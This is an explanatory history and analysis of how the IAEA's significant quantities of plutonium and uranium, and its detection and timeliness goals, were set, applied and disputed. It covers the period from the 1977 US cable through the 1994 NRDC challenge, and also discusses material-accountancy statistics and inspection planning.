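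The task of supplying numbers went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* dates it to 1975. According to Cochran, SAGSI found four things in the objective that needed a number:

- the amount of missing material that inspectors should be able to detect
- the time within which they should detect it
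- the probability that they would detect it
- the probability of a false alarm, in which they report a diversion that never happened

It called these the detection goals. The last one is not in paragraph 28, but the others mean little without it, because an inspector could catch every diversion simply by raising the alarm at every plant every year.

SAGSI gave the IAEA its recommended values in 1977. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging how well safeguards were working, and the agency accepted them as guidelines, not requirements. The IAEA could fall short of a guideline, unlike a requirement, without breaking a commitment, and the shortfall would show where it needed more staff or better instruments. It had good reason to prefer guidelines in 1977, when nobody knew how many plants could meet the values.

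### Cable 254712

Papers that the United States declassified in 2025 show how it chose its own position on these goals in 1977. Lyman (2025), in *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk*, an extract from an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls them an important part of the evidence for researchers studying the "murky origins" of the safeguards system. The main document is State Department cable 254712, dated 23 October 1977. The papers also include a February 1978 document from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulating American civil nuclear plants from the Atomic Energy Commission.

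The NRC paper *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978) gives the background to the cable. James Shea and Clifford Smith, who ran the NRC's offices for international programmes and for safeguards, wrote it to explain to their commissioners why the government had sent out a policy that the NRC had not cleared. During 1977 an informal group from four agencies had discussed numerical goals for the IAEA, to advise Carl Bennett, the American member of SAGSI. Officials wanted a statement of the government's views ready for SAGSI's meeting on 28 September, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was drafting it, missed that date.

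The drafters circulated a revised version around 29 September. The NRC sent comments within a week, and the drafters accepted some but not several of the major ones. On 7 October the NRC's safeguards office suggested that the government write a report to support the proposed figures. The other agencies apparently thought there was no time, because the United States wanted to put its position on record before its upcoming safeguards talks in Europe with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear authority. Two days before the talks began, the State Department sent the cable to Vienna, Tokyo and the American embassies in all nine European Community countries.

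Shea and Smith told the commissioners that "no formal study or analyses had been conducted" to arrive at the criteria. Nobody had rigorously checked whether the figures, most of which came from the arms control agency, were consistent with one another. Shea and Smith had an interest in saying this because the drafters had overruled their staff, but their paper was confidential and the commissioners could easily have checked the claim with the other agencies.

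The cable set out how much material the IAEA should be able to detect if it went missing anywhere in a state within a year. The limit for plutonium was 8 kg, whatever its isotopes, except for material that was more than 80 percent plutonium-238. The State Department used its own categories for uranium, "high fissile content" and "low fissile content", divided at 10 percent. Above 10 percent, the limit was 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of uranium-233, with a rule for adding the two together in a mixture. Below 10 percent, the limit was 75 kg of uranium-235, though the department said 100 kg would also be acceptable. The limit for thorium was 20 tonnes.

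The department was prepared to accept a line at 20 percent rather than insist on 10, but understood that the IAEA had "practical problems" in telling materials apart at that level, which the cable does not explain. The department also declined to support an intermediate category beginning at 10 percent, so someone had evidently suggested one. Such a category would have revived the distinction that Lawrence Hafstad drew in 1954, when he judged uranium up to 10 percent safe in any quantity and wanted to limit the quantity of anything richer.

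The other goals were demanding. Inspectors were to have a 95 to 99 percent chance of detecting a loss of plutonium or high-fissile uranium, and a 90 percent chance for low-fissile uranium and thorium, with false alarms in 1 to 5 percent of cases. Cameras and other surveillance were to reveal the removal of a goal quantity of plutonium or high-fissile uranium within a week, or within two to three months if the material was in irradiated fuel. The department reasoned that inspectors' deadlines should depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. It also wanted the goals to be based on the danger, and objected to lowering them to match what inspectors could currently do. Any gap between the goals and the IAEA's performance would show how much more money and research the agency needed.

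That is a defensible way to set a goal, but it works only if somebody has assessed the danger, and the cable contains no reasoning that connects the danger to 8 kg or 25 kg. For low-fissile uranium, the willingness to accept either 75 or 100 kg suggests that no calculation existed, because a figure calculated from the risk could not usually be raised by a third.

The cable went out after SAGSI's September meeting had ended, so it cannot have influenced that meeting, and it does not show that Washington gave SAGSI its numbers. American views could have reached the group earlier through Bennett, and the American mission to the IAEA had been receiving guidance on safeguards for two years. SAGSI's discussions could also have influenced the drafters, or both could have taken 8 kg and 25 kg from the UN report, which was on public sale for $1.25.

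### The NRC's objections

The NRC staff attached eleven comments on the cable to the February paper. The staff agreed that goal quantities had some uses, such as helping the IAEA decide how often to inspect a plant, when to keep inspectors there all the time, and which countries to report to its Board of Governors. But inspectors did not need a goal quantity to choose their methods for checking a plant's measurements, and the staff doubted that the advantages outweighed the harm.

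One harm the staff feared was that a goal of 8 kg would suggest that smaller amounts could go missing without raising a safeguards concern. They headed one comment "Goal Quantities Should not be Considered as Tolerable Diversion Quantities", and warned that the cable's wording might suggest that the IAEA could ignore any plant holding less than a goal quantity. They regarded repeated small diversions, which the IAEA now calls protracted diversion, as a safeguards problem in their own right.

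They also doubted that inspectors could meet the goals. They thought a goal could be ambitious but should be "achievable by some perceived means in some reasonable time frame", and that an impractical one might discredit the idea of setting goals. The 8 kg limit applied to a whole country, and they thought it would be difficult to meet in a country with a nuclear industry as large as America's. For plutonium, it might be impossible in any country with a reprocessing plant that handled 100 tonnes or more of spent fuel a year.

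A rough calculation supports them. Suppose inspectors compare the plutonium a plant should hold with the plutonium they measure, and the errors in that comparison follow a bell curve. If they accept a 5 percent false-alarm rate and want a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation of those errors. For 8 kg, the standard deviation can then be at most 2.4 kg. With 1 percent false alarms and a 99 percent chance of detection, the multiple rises to about 4.7 and the limit falls to 1.7 kg. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1 percent plutonium, so a plant handling 100 tonnes a year processes around 1,000 kg of plutonium. Over a year, its measurements would have to be accurate to about a quarter of 1 percent, or better. Almost thirty years after the cable, Cochran put the usual discrepancy in such plants' books at 0.5 to 1 percent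 of what passed through them.

The two ends of the ranges in the cable therefore require quite different performance from a plant's instruments. The NRC staff made the same point without calculations, writing that some combinations of detection and false-alarm rates might be practical and others "virtually impossible". They said the government should find out which before it recommended any. They also saw no reason to require a lower chance of detection for low-fissile uranium, because the larger quantity already accounted for the lower danger.

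Surveillance could make up for some of the weakness in measurement, but the staff thought the cable's goals for surveillance were too ambitious as well. They questioned whether the IAEA could detect a removal within a week under the powers INFCIRC/153 gave it. The State Department also wanted to be sure that nobody could move unreported material into or out of certain plants without the inspectors' knowledge. The staff wrote that this would require inspectors to keep a 24-hour watch on every building that held nuclear material and search every person and package going in or out. They supported the aim but questioned putting it in the cable when nobody could achieve it.

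The staff wanted the enrichment line set at 20 percent for consistency. American domestic rules already used that figure, the cable contained no rationale for a different one, and "in the absence of any additional information" the staff thought the United States should promote its own definition abroad. Neither the staff nor the State Department discussed what a weapon maker could do with uranium enriched to 15 percent.

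Their objection to the 75 kg limit fits poorly with that preference. They thought the limit for low-fissile uranium was "disproportionately small" beside the limit for high-fissile uranium, since 25 kg of high-fissile uranium could go directly into an explosive and no amount of low-fissile uranium could. They wrote that either the 25 kg was too high or the 75 kg was too low. In the cable, low-fissile uranium meant uranium below 10 percent, and Hafstad had reached much the same conclusion about that material. But the staff had just asked to move the line to 20 percent, which would add uranium between 10 and 20 percent to the low category, and they offered no evidence that this added material could not go directly into an explosive.

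The comparison also depends on what the quantity for low-enriched uranium is meant to measure. 75 kg does look small as a measure of how easily someone could use the material as it stands, but large as a measure of what the material could become. Cochran notes that 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent makes about three significant quantities of HEU once enriched further. The extra time a state would need for that step is a reason to inspect low-enriched uranium less often, but not a reason to require that three weapons' worth go missing before the loss counts as significant.

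Shea and Smith proposed sending the comments by 27 February 1978 to Frank Houck of the arms control agency, who chaired a new working group on improving IAEA safeguards. By then the government was describing the figures as "desirable goals" that inspectors could not yet meet, and it promised to keep them under review.

### The 1980 glossary

The IAEA published its first safeguards glossary in 1980. According to Lyman, in the article that Moore quotes, the glossary separated direct-use from indirect-use uranium at 20 percent enrichment and gave each the significant quantity it has today. The NRC staff had wanted that enrichment line, though nothing shows that their comments influenced the choice. The IAEA did not adopt the larger quantity they wanted for low-enriched uranium, and it used the smaller of the two figures the State Department would have accepted.

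| Document | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium | Low-enriched uranium | Purpose of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN report, 1967 | 8 kg, weapons-grade | 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium | none | Estimating the cost of a warhead |
| State Department cable, 1977 | 8 kg, almost any isotopic mix | 25 kg of uranium-235, at 10 percent enrichment or more | 75 or 100 kg of uranium-235 | Setting a loss that the IAEA should detect |
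| IAEA glossary, 1980 | 8 kg | 25 kg of uranium-235, at 20 percent enrichment or more | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Planning inspections |

An official reading SAGSI's advice in 1977 would have seen that the figures were provisional. The glossary prints them in a table under "significant quantity", which looks like a definition of the words in paragraph 28. Printing them there did not change their legal standing, but the advisory group's working assumptions became, for most practical purposes, the meaning of a term in agreements that governments had already signed.

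### Estimate, convenience and negotiation

The 8 kg of plutonium and the 25 kg of uranium are the only figures in the table based on a known technical estimate, but the people who adapted them for inspectors changed what they measured. The Swedish figure was 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which the UN consultants took to be 90 to 95 percent uranium-235, so it contained 22.5 to 23.75 kg of that isotope. The IAEA's figure is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is 5 to 11 percent more. For plutonium, the UN figure applied to metal that was 95 percent plutonium-239, the isotope weapon makers prefer, and the IAEA applies it to nearly every mixture. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate. They simplified the accounts, because one figure could cover nearly all plutonium and another all HEU, but the Swedish study does not strictly support either of the IAEA's values.

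Convenience explains more of the minor entries. The UN consultants gave no quantity for uranium-233. Ten years later the State Department gave it 8 kg, the same as plutonium, without a reason, and the IAEA's table has the same figure. In the cable, the department also capped any missing low-fissile uranium at 20 tonnes in total weight, on the grounds that states could exempt up to 20 tonnes of depleted uranium from safeguards. The IAEA's table has 20 tonnes for depleted uranium, 20 tonnes for thorium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium, all matching the exemption limits in INFCIRC/153. The natural uranium figure also roughly matches the 75 kg for low-enriched uranium in uranium-235 content, so there may have been two reasons for choosing it. The other two figures appear to have been taken from the exemption limits, which are an administrative rule.

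The papers show officials bargaining most clearly over low-enriched uranium and the enrichment line that defines it. American officials entered the talks preferring a 10 percent line but ready to accept 20 percent, and they were content with either 75 or 100 kg. The American regulator wanted 20 percent for consistency and thought 75 kg was too strict. None of them supported a position with a calculation, and there is no sign that the IAEA's "practical problems" with 20 percent concerned weapons.

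The choice of 20 percent nevertheless had large consequences for uranium enriched to just below that level. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) summarised Lyman's article as showing an urgent need for an international review of small reactors that use fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. At 19.75 percent enrichment, 380 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235. This counts as one significant quantity of indirect-use material under the glossary's line, but would count as three significant quantities of direct-use material under the line the State Department preferred in October 1977.

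## From 1980: how the quantities set inspections

The table in the 1980 glossary listed how much missing material counted as significant, but not how often to visit a plant or how much to check there. To plan inspections, the IAEA combines the SQ with a deadline for detecting a loss and a probability of detecting it.

### From a quantity to a visit

The IAEA sets an inspection goal for each site, with one part for quantity and one for time. Plant operators take stock of their nuclear material, usually once a year. To meet the quantity part, inspectors must check enough of this material to conclude that nobody has diverted an SQ or more since the last stocktaking. They must also be able to conclude that the site has not produced or separated direct-use material without declaring it. For the time part, inspectors return between stocktakings to look for abrupt diversion, because the loss of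 8 kg of plutonium could otherwise go undiscovered for a year.

How often inspectors return depends on the conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn a category of material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. The estimate assumes the state has already built the plants it needs, tested its processes and finished every non-nuclear part. It leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the device.

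| Category of material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233, unirradiated, as metal | 7 to 10 days | one month |
| The same materials, unirradiated, in other forms | 1 to 3 weeks | one month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | three months |
| LEU, natural and depleted uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | one year |

The goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition of the glossary, which Cochran quotes. The goal equals the longest conversion time in the bottom two rows but exceeds it in the top two. In those cases, a state as well prepared as the IAEA assumes could finish its metal parts before the next visit was due. Cochran compared the estimate of 7 to 10 days with the American record from 1945 and found it reasonable, but he called the one-month goal "puzzling". He added that inspectors came less often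 than the goals required, because the agency was short of money and member states resisted more visits.

Cochran also thought that both the conversion time and the goal were far too short for diplomacy. The IAEA's staff would need longer than that just to report to the Board of Governors and have the Board inform the UN Security Council. More frequent visits would address his first complaint but not this one. If conversion takes a week or two, everyone else has only that long to respond, even when inspectors discover a loss on the first day. His second complaint is therefore really about which materials a state should hold at all.

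The SQ also affects how much inspectors check on each visit. Suppose a store holds 200 sealed containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so that one SQ fills four containers. If four were empty, an inspector who measured 32 containers chosen at random would have about a 50 percent chance of picking at least one of them. A 90 percent chance would require measuring 87. The chance of missing all four is roughly the fraction of containers left unchecked, raised to the fourth power. One drawback of lowering the SQ is that inspectors would have to measure more containers. If the SQ were 4 kg, it would fill only two containers, and a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty container would require measuring 137.

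When the State Department proposed detection goals in 1977, it wanted a 95 to 99 percent chance of detecting a loss of plutonium. The IAEA now chooses the probability to suit the task. For example, its glossary describes an inspection of fresh fuel in which inspectors count all the items and then measure enough of them for a 50 percent chance of finding a gross defect, meaning an item with most or all of its material missing. A 50 percent chance may be adequate because inspectors rarely rely on a single check, and because even odds of exposure might be enough to deter a government. Nobody knows how strong that deterrent would be, and the IAEA itself calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

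### The jump at 20 percent

At 20 percent enrichment, uranium moves from the bottom row of that table to the top two, so both the SQ and the timeliness goal change. One SQ is about 380 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent, with a timeliness goal of one year, and 125 kg at 20 percent, with a goal of one month. The next table compares two 125 kg batches, one on each side of the line.

| 125 kg of uranium | At 19.75 percent | At 20 percent |
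|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 content | 24.7 kg | 25 kg |
| Class | Indirect-use | Direct-use |
| Significant quantities | 0.33 | 1 |
| Timeliness goal | one year | one month |
| Effective kilograms | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The second batch contains about 300 grams more uranium-235 than the first. Because of that difference, it counts as three times as many SQs, and the deadline for detecting its loss is one-twelfth as long. This gives fuel suppliers a reason to stay just below the line, and 19.75 percent is a common enrichment for research-reactor fuel.

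The last row uses the effective kilogram, which paragraph 104 of INFCIRC/153 defines. The number of effective kilograms of uranium depends on the square of the enrichment, so the two batches differ by only about 2.5 percent. For plutonium, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms.

The IAEA uses the SQ to set the size of the loss that inspectors look for, and the effective kilogram mostly to help decide which rules apply to which sites and shipments. The five nuclear-weapon states, for instance, have told the IAEA that they will give at least ten days' notice before exporting more than one effective kilogram to a state without nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 79 of INFCIRC/153, a site that neither holds nor handles more than five effective kilograms in a year is subject to only one routine inspection a year. The batch at 20 percent comes to exactly five effective kilograms,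 so a site with only that batch would apparently be due one routine inspection a year, although the timeliness goal for its uranium is one month.

A smooth measure avoids treating nearly identical batches very differently, and it gives suppliers less reason to aim just below a particular enrichment. It would also reflect the growing concern as a stock's enrichment rose from 5 to 15 percent, whereas the SQ count rises only in proportion to the uranium-235 content and the stock stays in the same class.

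But inspections still need thresholds, because an inspector either visits in a given month or does not. Measuring stocks in effective kilograms sets the thresholds at one and five effective kilograms instead of at an enrichment level. An operator could just as well keep a stock slightly below five effective kilograms as keep its enrichment slightly below 20 percent.

The formula also gives very different materials the same value. Thirty tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel at 4 percent enrichment count as 48 effective kilograms, as do 48 kg of separated plutonium. No one planning inspections would treat those stocks alike, and the direct-use and indirect-use classes exist to keep them apart. A kilogram of plutonium also counts the same as a kilogram of pure uranium-235 in effective kilograms, but about three times as much when measured in SQs. A better formula could correct that, but writing it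 would require deciding how dangerous uranium is at every enrichment, while a single line requires the IAEA to defend only one such judgment.

### Material unaccounted for

To judge whether an SQ has gone missing, inspectors need to know how much material a site should have. The IAEA divides sites into material balance areas, in which the operator records everything that enters and leaves. The operator adds receipts and any new production to the opening stock, subtracts shipments and other removals, and compares the result with what is physically there. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

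MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If the operator measures 107 kg, the MUF is 3 kg. The MUF is negative when the operator measures more than the records show.

At a site that handles only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never get zero, because every measurement has an error and some material stays in pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate it.

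The error grows with the amount a plant handles, because not all measurement errors cancel out. Suppose a plant measures 800 kg of plutonium in 100 batches of 8 kg, each with an error of 1 percent, or 0.08 kg. If the errors are random, some readings are too high and others too low, and the total is typically off by only about 0.8 kg. If the instrument always reads 1 percent high, the total is off by 8 kg. This second kind of error grows in proportion to throughput, but the SQ is 8 kg for a plant of any size.

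The IAEA publishes the standard deviation it expects when different kinds of plant close a material balance. It is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 percent for making uranium fuel, 0.5 percent for making plutonium fuel and 1 percent for reprocessing plants that separate plutonium. The agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience, and the 2022 glossary still lists them. Instruments have improved since the 1970s, so a modern plant may well have a lower uncertainty.

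Cochran applied his figure for the usual discrepancy, 0.5 to 1 percent, to a small reprocessing plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium. The plant's plutonium records would be off by 4 to 8 kg a year, or half to one SQ. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, so their discrepancy would be five to ten SQs a year.

The last column below gives the chance that a single yearly balance would reveal the loss of one SQ, assuming that errors follow a bell curve with Cochran's percentages as standard deviations and that inspectors accept a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

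| Plutonium handled in a year | Uncertainty | Error | Error in SQs | Chance of detecting a loss of one SQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 0.5 percent | 4 kg | 0.5 | 64 percent |
| 800 kg | 1 percent | 8 kg | 1 | 26 percent |
| 8,000 kg | 0.5 percent | 40 kg | 5 | 7 percent |
| 8,000 kg | 1 percent | 80 kg | 10 | 6 percent |

At the larger plant, the alarm would go off almost as often with nothing missing as with a whole SQ missing. Inspectors could improve their chances of detecting a loss by accepting more false alarms, but even at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, an agency that closed 100 such balances a year would expect about five false alarms. Each would require an investigation and might cast unfounded suspicion on a government.

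### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

At plants with a large throughput, the IAEA can use near-real-time accountancy rather than rely on one yearly balance. The operator keeps detailed, continually updated records, and inspectors draw up balances much more often. Less material passes through the plant between balances, so the error in each is smaller and a sudden loss is easier to detect. The method helps less with detecting a slow loss, because errors that recur in every balance still add up over the year.

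The agency also uses containment, which means physical barriers such as walls, locked containers and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and surveillance, which mostly means cameras. If a seal on a store of plutonium is intact, inspectors have good reason to think the amount inside has not changed, and they may not need to measure it all again. In 2023 the IAEA received data remotely from 165 facilities. Inspectors also check whether a plant matches the design the state declared, and they wipe surfaces and analyse the particles they pick up. This environmental sampling has greatly improved the agency's ability to detect undeclared HEU production at enrichment plants since 1995, according to the analyst Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes.

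These methods work better at sealed stores and LEU enrichment plants than at reprocessing plants. A sealed store should stay closed and an enrichment plant licensed for LEU should contain no traces of HEU, so an opened store or a trace of HEU suggests a problem. A reprocessing plant is full of plutonium that moves every day in normal work. Traces of plutonium there are expected and so are not evidence of misuse, and inspectors using camera footage have to distinguish an improper movement from many proper ones.

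Cochran argued that, unless someone informed on it, a state with a large declared reprocessing plant could divert an SQ undetected in about a month, and a state with a small plant could do so in a year. He concluded that the IAEA should stop assuming such a state needs one to three months to convert plutonium in spent fuel, and should treat the plutonium as already separated, which would shorten the deadline from three months to one.

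His case is strong where accounting is the main evidence. Whether it holds for a whole plant depends on how much the other measures add. That is hard to establish, because an unbroken seal or an uneventful recording has no margin of error in kilograms to compare with the MUF. An inspector can combine such evidence into a reasonable judgment that nothing has gone missing, but at a large reprocessing plant the inspector cannot show from accounting alone that the loss was less than the SQ of 8 kg. The IAEA describes its aim as credible assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible.

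### Different schedules for different states

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA drew up the Safeguards Criteria, inspection rules that prescribed the same work at the same type of site in every state. During those years it also discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states that had comprehensive agreements. Better checks on declared plants would not have revealed work elsewhere, so the agency began to look at each state's nuclear activities as a whole. In 1997 its board approved a model additional protocol, an extra agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and wider access.

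If a state has such a protocol and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. After drawing this conclusion, which it first did in 1999, the agency can reduce inspections at some of the state's declared sites and allow longer timeliness goals. The standard goals assume that a state may already have secret plants waiting for diverted material. If the agency has good grounds to believe that none exist, the state would need to build them first, which gives inspectors more time.

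The 2001 glossary defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, which was a limit on inspectors. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon, which depends on what the state can do. The 2022 chapter on safeguards concepts also omits the goals of one month, three months and one year, but it keeps the conversion times, and the SQ values are unchanged.

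The agency still uses the one-month goal. In a letter of 30 July 2025, it reminded Iran that the goal for detecting the diversion of one SQ of HEU was one month and that verification of Iran's stock was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In the same report, the agency describes timeliness goals as "performance targets" for its own work. In a June 2026 statement published by the IAEA (2026), its director general said that inspectors had been unable to verify 440 kg of Iranian HEU since June 2025. By then the delay was about twelve times the goal.

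The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how the agency now plans inspections in states with the broader conclusion. Analysts list the plausible paths by which a state could acquire material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. To keep the estimates consistent, experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret plant with standard times for processing one SQ. Paths that would take two years or less count as near-term, those of two to five years as medium-term, and those of five years or more as long-term. Short paths that involve sensitive material, such as HEU or separated plutonium, receive a higher detection goal and therefore more inspection. The agency then sets a target for each step on a path and chooses inspections to meet it.

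Under this method, analysts estimate how long a state would need to complete a path based on its industry, equipment and technical knowledge. But the IAEA defines every path as ending with the same quantity, one SQ, whether the state has decades of nuclear experience or a single research reactor. If greater skill lets a state build a weapon with less material, as critics of the SQ argue, the analysis will account for the time saved but not the material saved.

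By mid-2025 the IAEA had written or updated its plans for 45 states under the revised method. It reported that the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few, which it said was consistent with the need to stay within its existing resources. The United States had taken a very different position in 1977, arguing that goals should reflect the danger and expose any shortage of money. Better planning may have freed inspectors to concentrate on the right places. But because the agency considers the cost-effectiveness of inspections when it sets its targets, meeting them is weaker evidence that its resources are adequate than if it had based the targets on the danger alone.

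### Totals in SQs

The IAEA also uses the SQ to add up different nuclear materials, because a tonne of natural uranium is not comparable to a tonne of plutonium. In its report on safeguards in 2018, the IAEA (2019) said it had written state-level plans for 130 states with comprehensive agreements. Measured in SQs, those states held 97 percent of the material under safeguards in all states with such agreements.

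The IAEA had 235,939 SQs under safeguards in 2023, and it reported that the amount of material rose again in 2024. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, on a regular safeguards budget of €162 million and another €28 million in extra contributions. The regular budget works out at roughly €690 per SQ, but the agency does not spend it evenly, because an SQ of separated plutonium needs far more attention than one of natural uranium.

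The workload is likely to keep growing. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists expanding nuclear power programmes, more safeguards work and a constrained budget among the agency's difficulties. Madden, an IAEA safeguards evaluator, reports in the article *Viewpoint* that Massimo Aparo, the head of the agency's safeguards department, considers financial conditions more strained than ever. The article was published before the agency's November 2026 symposium.

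The growing total is a fair guide to how much accounting the agency has to do, but a poor guide to risk. One SQ in spent fuel unloaded from a power station raises the total as much as one SQ of newly made HEU. The 440 kg of Iranian HEU is less than one ten-thousandth of the world total in SQs, yet it was a main concern when the IAEA's board discussed the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025 in June 2026. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force. The IAEA could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities.

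## 1994 to 2025: the case that the quantities are too high, and the replies

In the summer of 1994, German police seized several lots of nuclear material, some of which had apparently come from Russia. One deal they broke up was reportedly for 4 kg of weapon-usable plutonium at a price of $250 million. That is half of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, which is 8 kg. On 18 August, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) wrote to Hans Blix, the agency's director general, and asked him to lower the figure to 1 kg.

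Cochran and Paine wanted the significant quantities for direct-use material cut about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Their 1995 paper, *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, sets out the technical case and reprints letters and newspaper reports from both sides of the dispute that followed the proposal.

### The NRDC's argument

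Cochran and Paine called the existing values "outdated, technically erroneous, and even dangerous". Their main complaint concerned the level of skill the values assumed. The IAEA had acknowledged in a footnote that states with nuclear weapons could manage with significantly less material by using "highly sophisticated techniques", but had set these aside as "special cases that need not be considered here". That footnote is about as close as the agency came to describing the kind of state the significant quantity was based on, one making its first weapon without the methods of the established powers.

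Cochran and Paine replied that American designers had known those methods by the early 1950s, and that the key information had since appeared in unclassified publications. Safeguards also apply to every state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Japan and Germany, whose nuclear industries are among the most advanced. They argued that a threshold meant for all these states has to assume that a state has access to advanced technology.

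They also made a stronger claim, that the values were too high even for a low-technology first weapon with an allowance for manufacturing losses. The IAEA could not have answered this by pointing to its choice of reference actor, because if the claim is right, the 8 kg figure is too high even for the state the agency had in mind.

The IAEA had increased its quantities to cover material lost in manufacture, but Cochran and Paine pointed out that a weapon maker could recover much of this material, so it was imprudent to count it as gone. They also thought a threshold should be considerably lower than the minimum a weapon needs, because a state could draw on more than one source. By that principle their own proposed values were too high, because they were about equal to their estimate of the minimum for a skilled designer and left no margin for a state that takes a little from each of several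 sites.

The proposal did not address an awkward side effect. Its new table covered only direct-use material. If the IAEA had adopted it and kept 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, the drop in the significant quantity at 20 percent enrichment would have grown from threefold to twenty-fivefold. One significant quantity would have been about 380 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent enrichment and 15 kg at 20 percent.

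Cochran and Paine also worried about how the public interpreted the numbers. They attached a list of press reports from the previous few weeks, which put the plutonium needed for one bomb at anywhere from about 6 kg to 10 kg. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated at the time that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kg, which people took to mean one or two bombs. Cochran and Paine thought it might mean five or more. Estimates of a country's arsenal could therefore differ severalfold for the same stock of plutonium, depending on which figure a journalist used.

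### Fifteen kilograms a year

Cochran and Paine imagined a small plutonium fuel plant in a state without nuclear weapons to show how the choice of significant quantity affects an inspection. The plant takes in about 700 kg of plutonium a year, and about 15 kg less comes out. The operator explains that this plutonium is held up in the sealed process equipment, and can measure it there indirectly, to within about 10 percent. If nobody cleans out the equipment, the plutonium builds up and the uncertainty grows with it.

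| End of year | Plutonium held up | Uncertainty at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 kg | 1.5 kg |
| 2 | 30 kg | 3.0 kg |
| 3 | 45 kg | 4.5 kg |
| 4 | 60 kg | 6.0 kg |
| 5 | 75 kg | 7.5 kg |
| 6 | 90 kg | 9.0 kg |

Suppose the IAEA becomes seriously concerned when the uncertainty reaches one significant quantity. If that quantity is 8 kg, the plant can run for about five years before then. If it is 1 kg, the uncertainty passes the limit after eight months, and the IAEA would then have to ask the operator to shut down and clean out the equipment. That is four years earlier, but still too late for Cochran and Paine, who wanted inspectors to discover a loss within one to three weeks.

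The example understates the IAEA's difficulty, because it allows an uncertainty as large as the quantity that inspectors are trying to detect. If the 10 percent is a standard deviation, and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss with 5 percent false alarms, the uncertainty can be no more than about three-tenths of the loss. The plant would reach that maximum after about nineteen months with a limit of 8 kg, and after about ten weeks with a limit of 1 kg.

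It also leaves out better measurement as a remedy. An operator who could measure the trapped plutonium to about 1.3 percent could run for five years before the uncertainty reached 1 kg. Without such instruments, the choice of a significant quantity in effect determines how often a plant has to stop work, which helps to explain why the industry reacted so badly to the proposal.

### The agency's answers

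The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates, including the 8 kg figure, were too high, and that countries with sophisticated weapon programmes could make a bomb with less. But he said, "We are in the hands of our member states", which set the benchmarks. By his account, the agency's members, then numbering 121, preferred the higher figures partly because lower ones would make inspections cost substantially more. The IAEA was spending $68 million a year on inspections, with 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries. Kyd estimated that this sum could easily double if inspectors had to account for cumulative losses at lower levels.

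His remark about member states describes the politics more accurately than the law. The agency could change its figure without reopening any treaty, but its members would have to approve the budget for the change.

Bruno Pellaud, the deputy director general in charge of safeguards, replied formally on 13 September. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old (the UN report that first gave 8 kg and 25 kg dated from 1967), but wrote that the agency had reviewed them repeatedly. Each review, he said, had considered mass, isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found "not sufficient justification" to change the values.

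The glossary defines a significant quantity as an amount of material for which the making of an explosive cannot be excluded, and the last item on Pellaud's list, the cost of inspection, has no bearing on that. If cost helped to keep the figure at 8 kg, the figure is partly a budget decision, although the definition presents it as a judgment about weapons. In 1977 the State Department had objected to setting goals this way.

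Pellaud also argued that the level of assurance is a continuum and not a step function, since inspectors have some probability of detecting the diversion of any amount. This is true, so 8 kg is not a threshold below which diversion goes unnoticed. But how much assurance this provides depends on how quickly the probability falls as the amount gets smaller. At a plant whose yearly plutonium balance has a standard error of 4 kg, inspectors who accept 5 percent false alarms have a 64 percent chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg from the balance alone. The chance is 26 percent for 4 kg and 8 percent for 1 kg, which is barely above the false-alarm rate.

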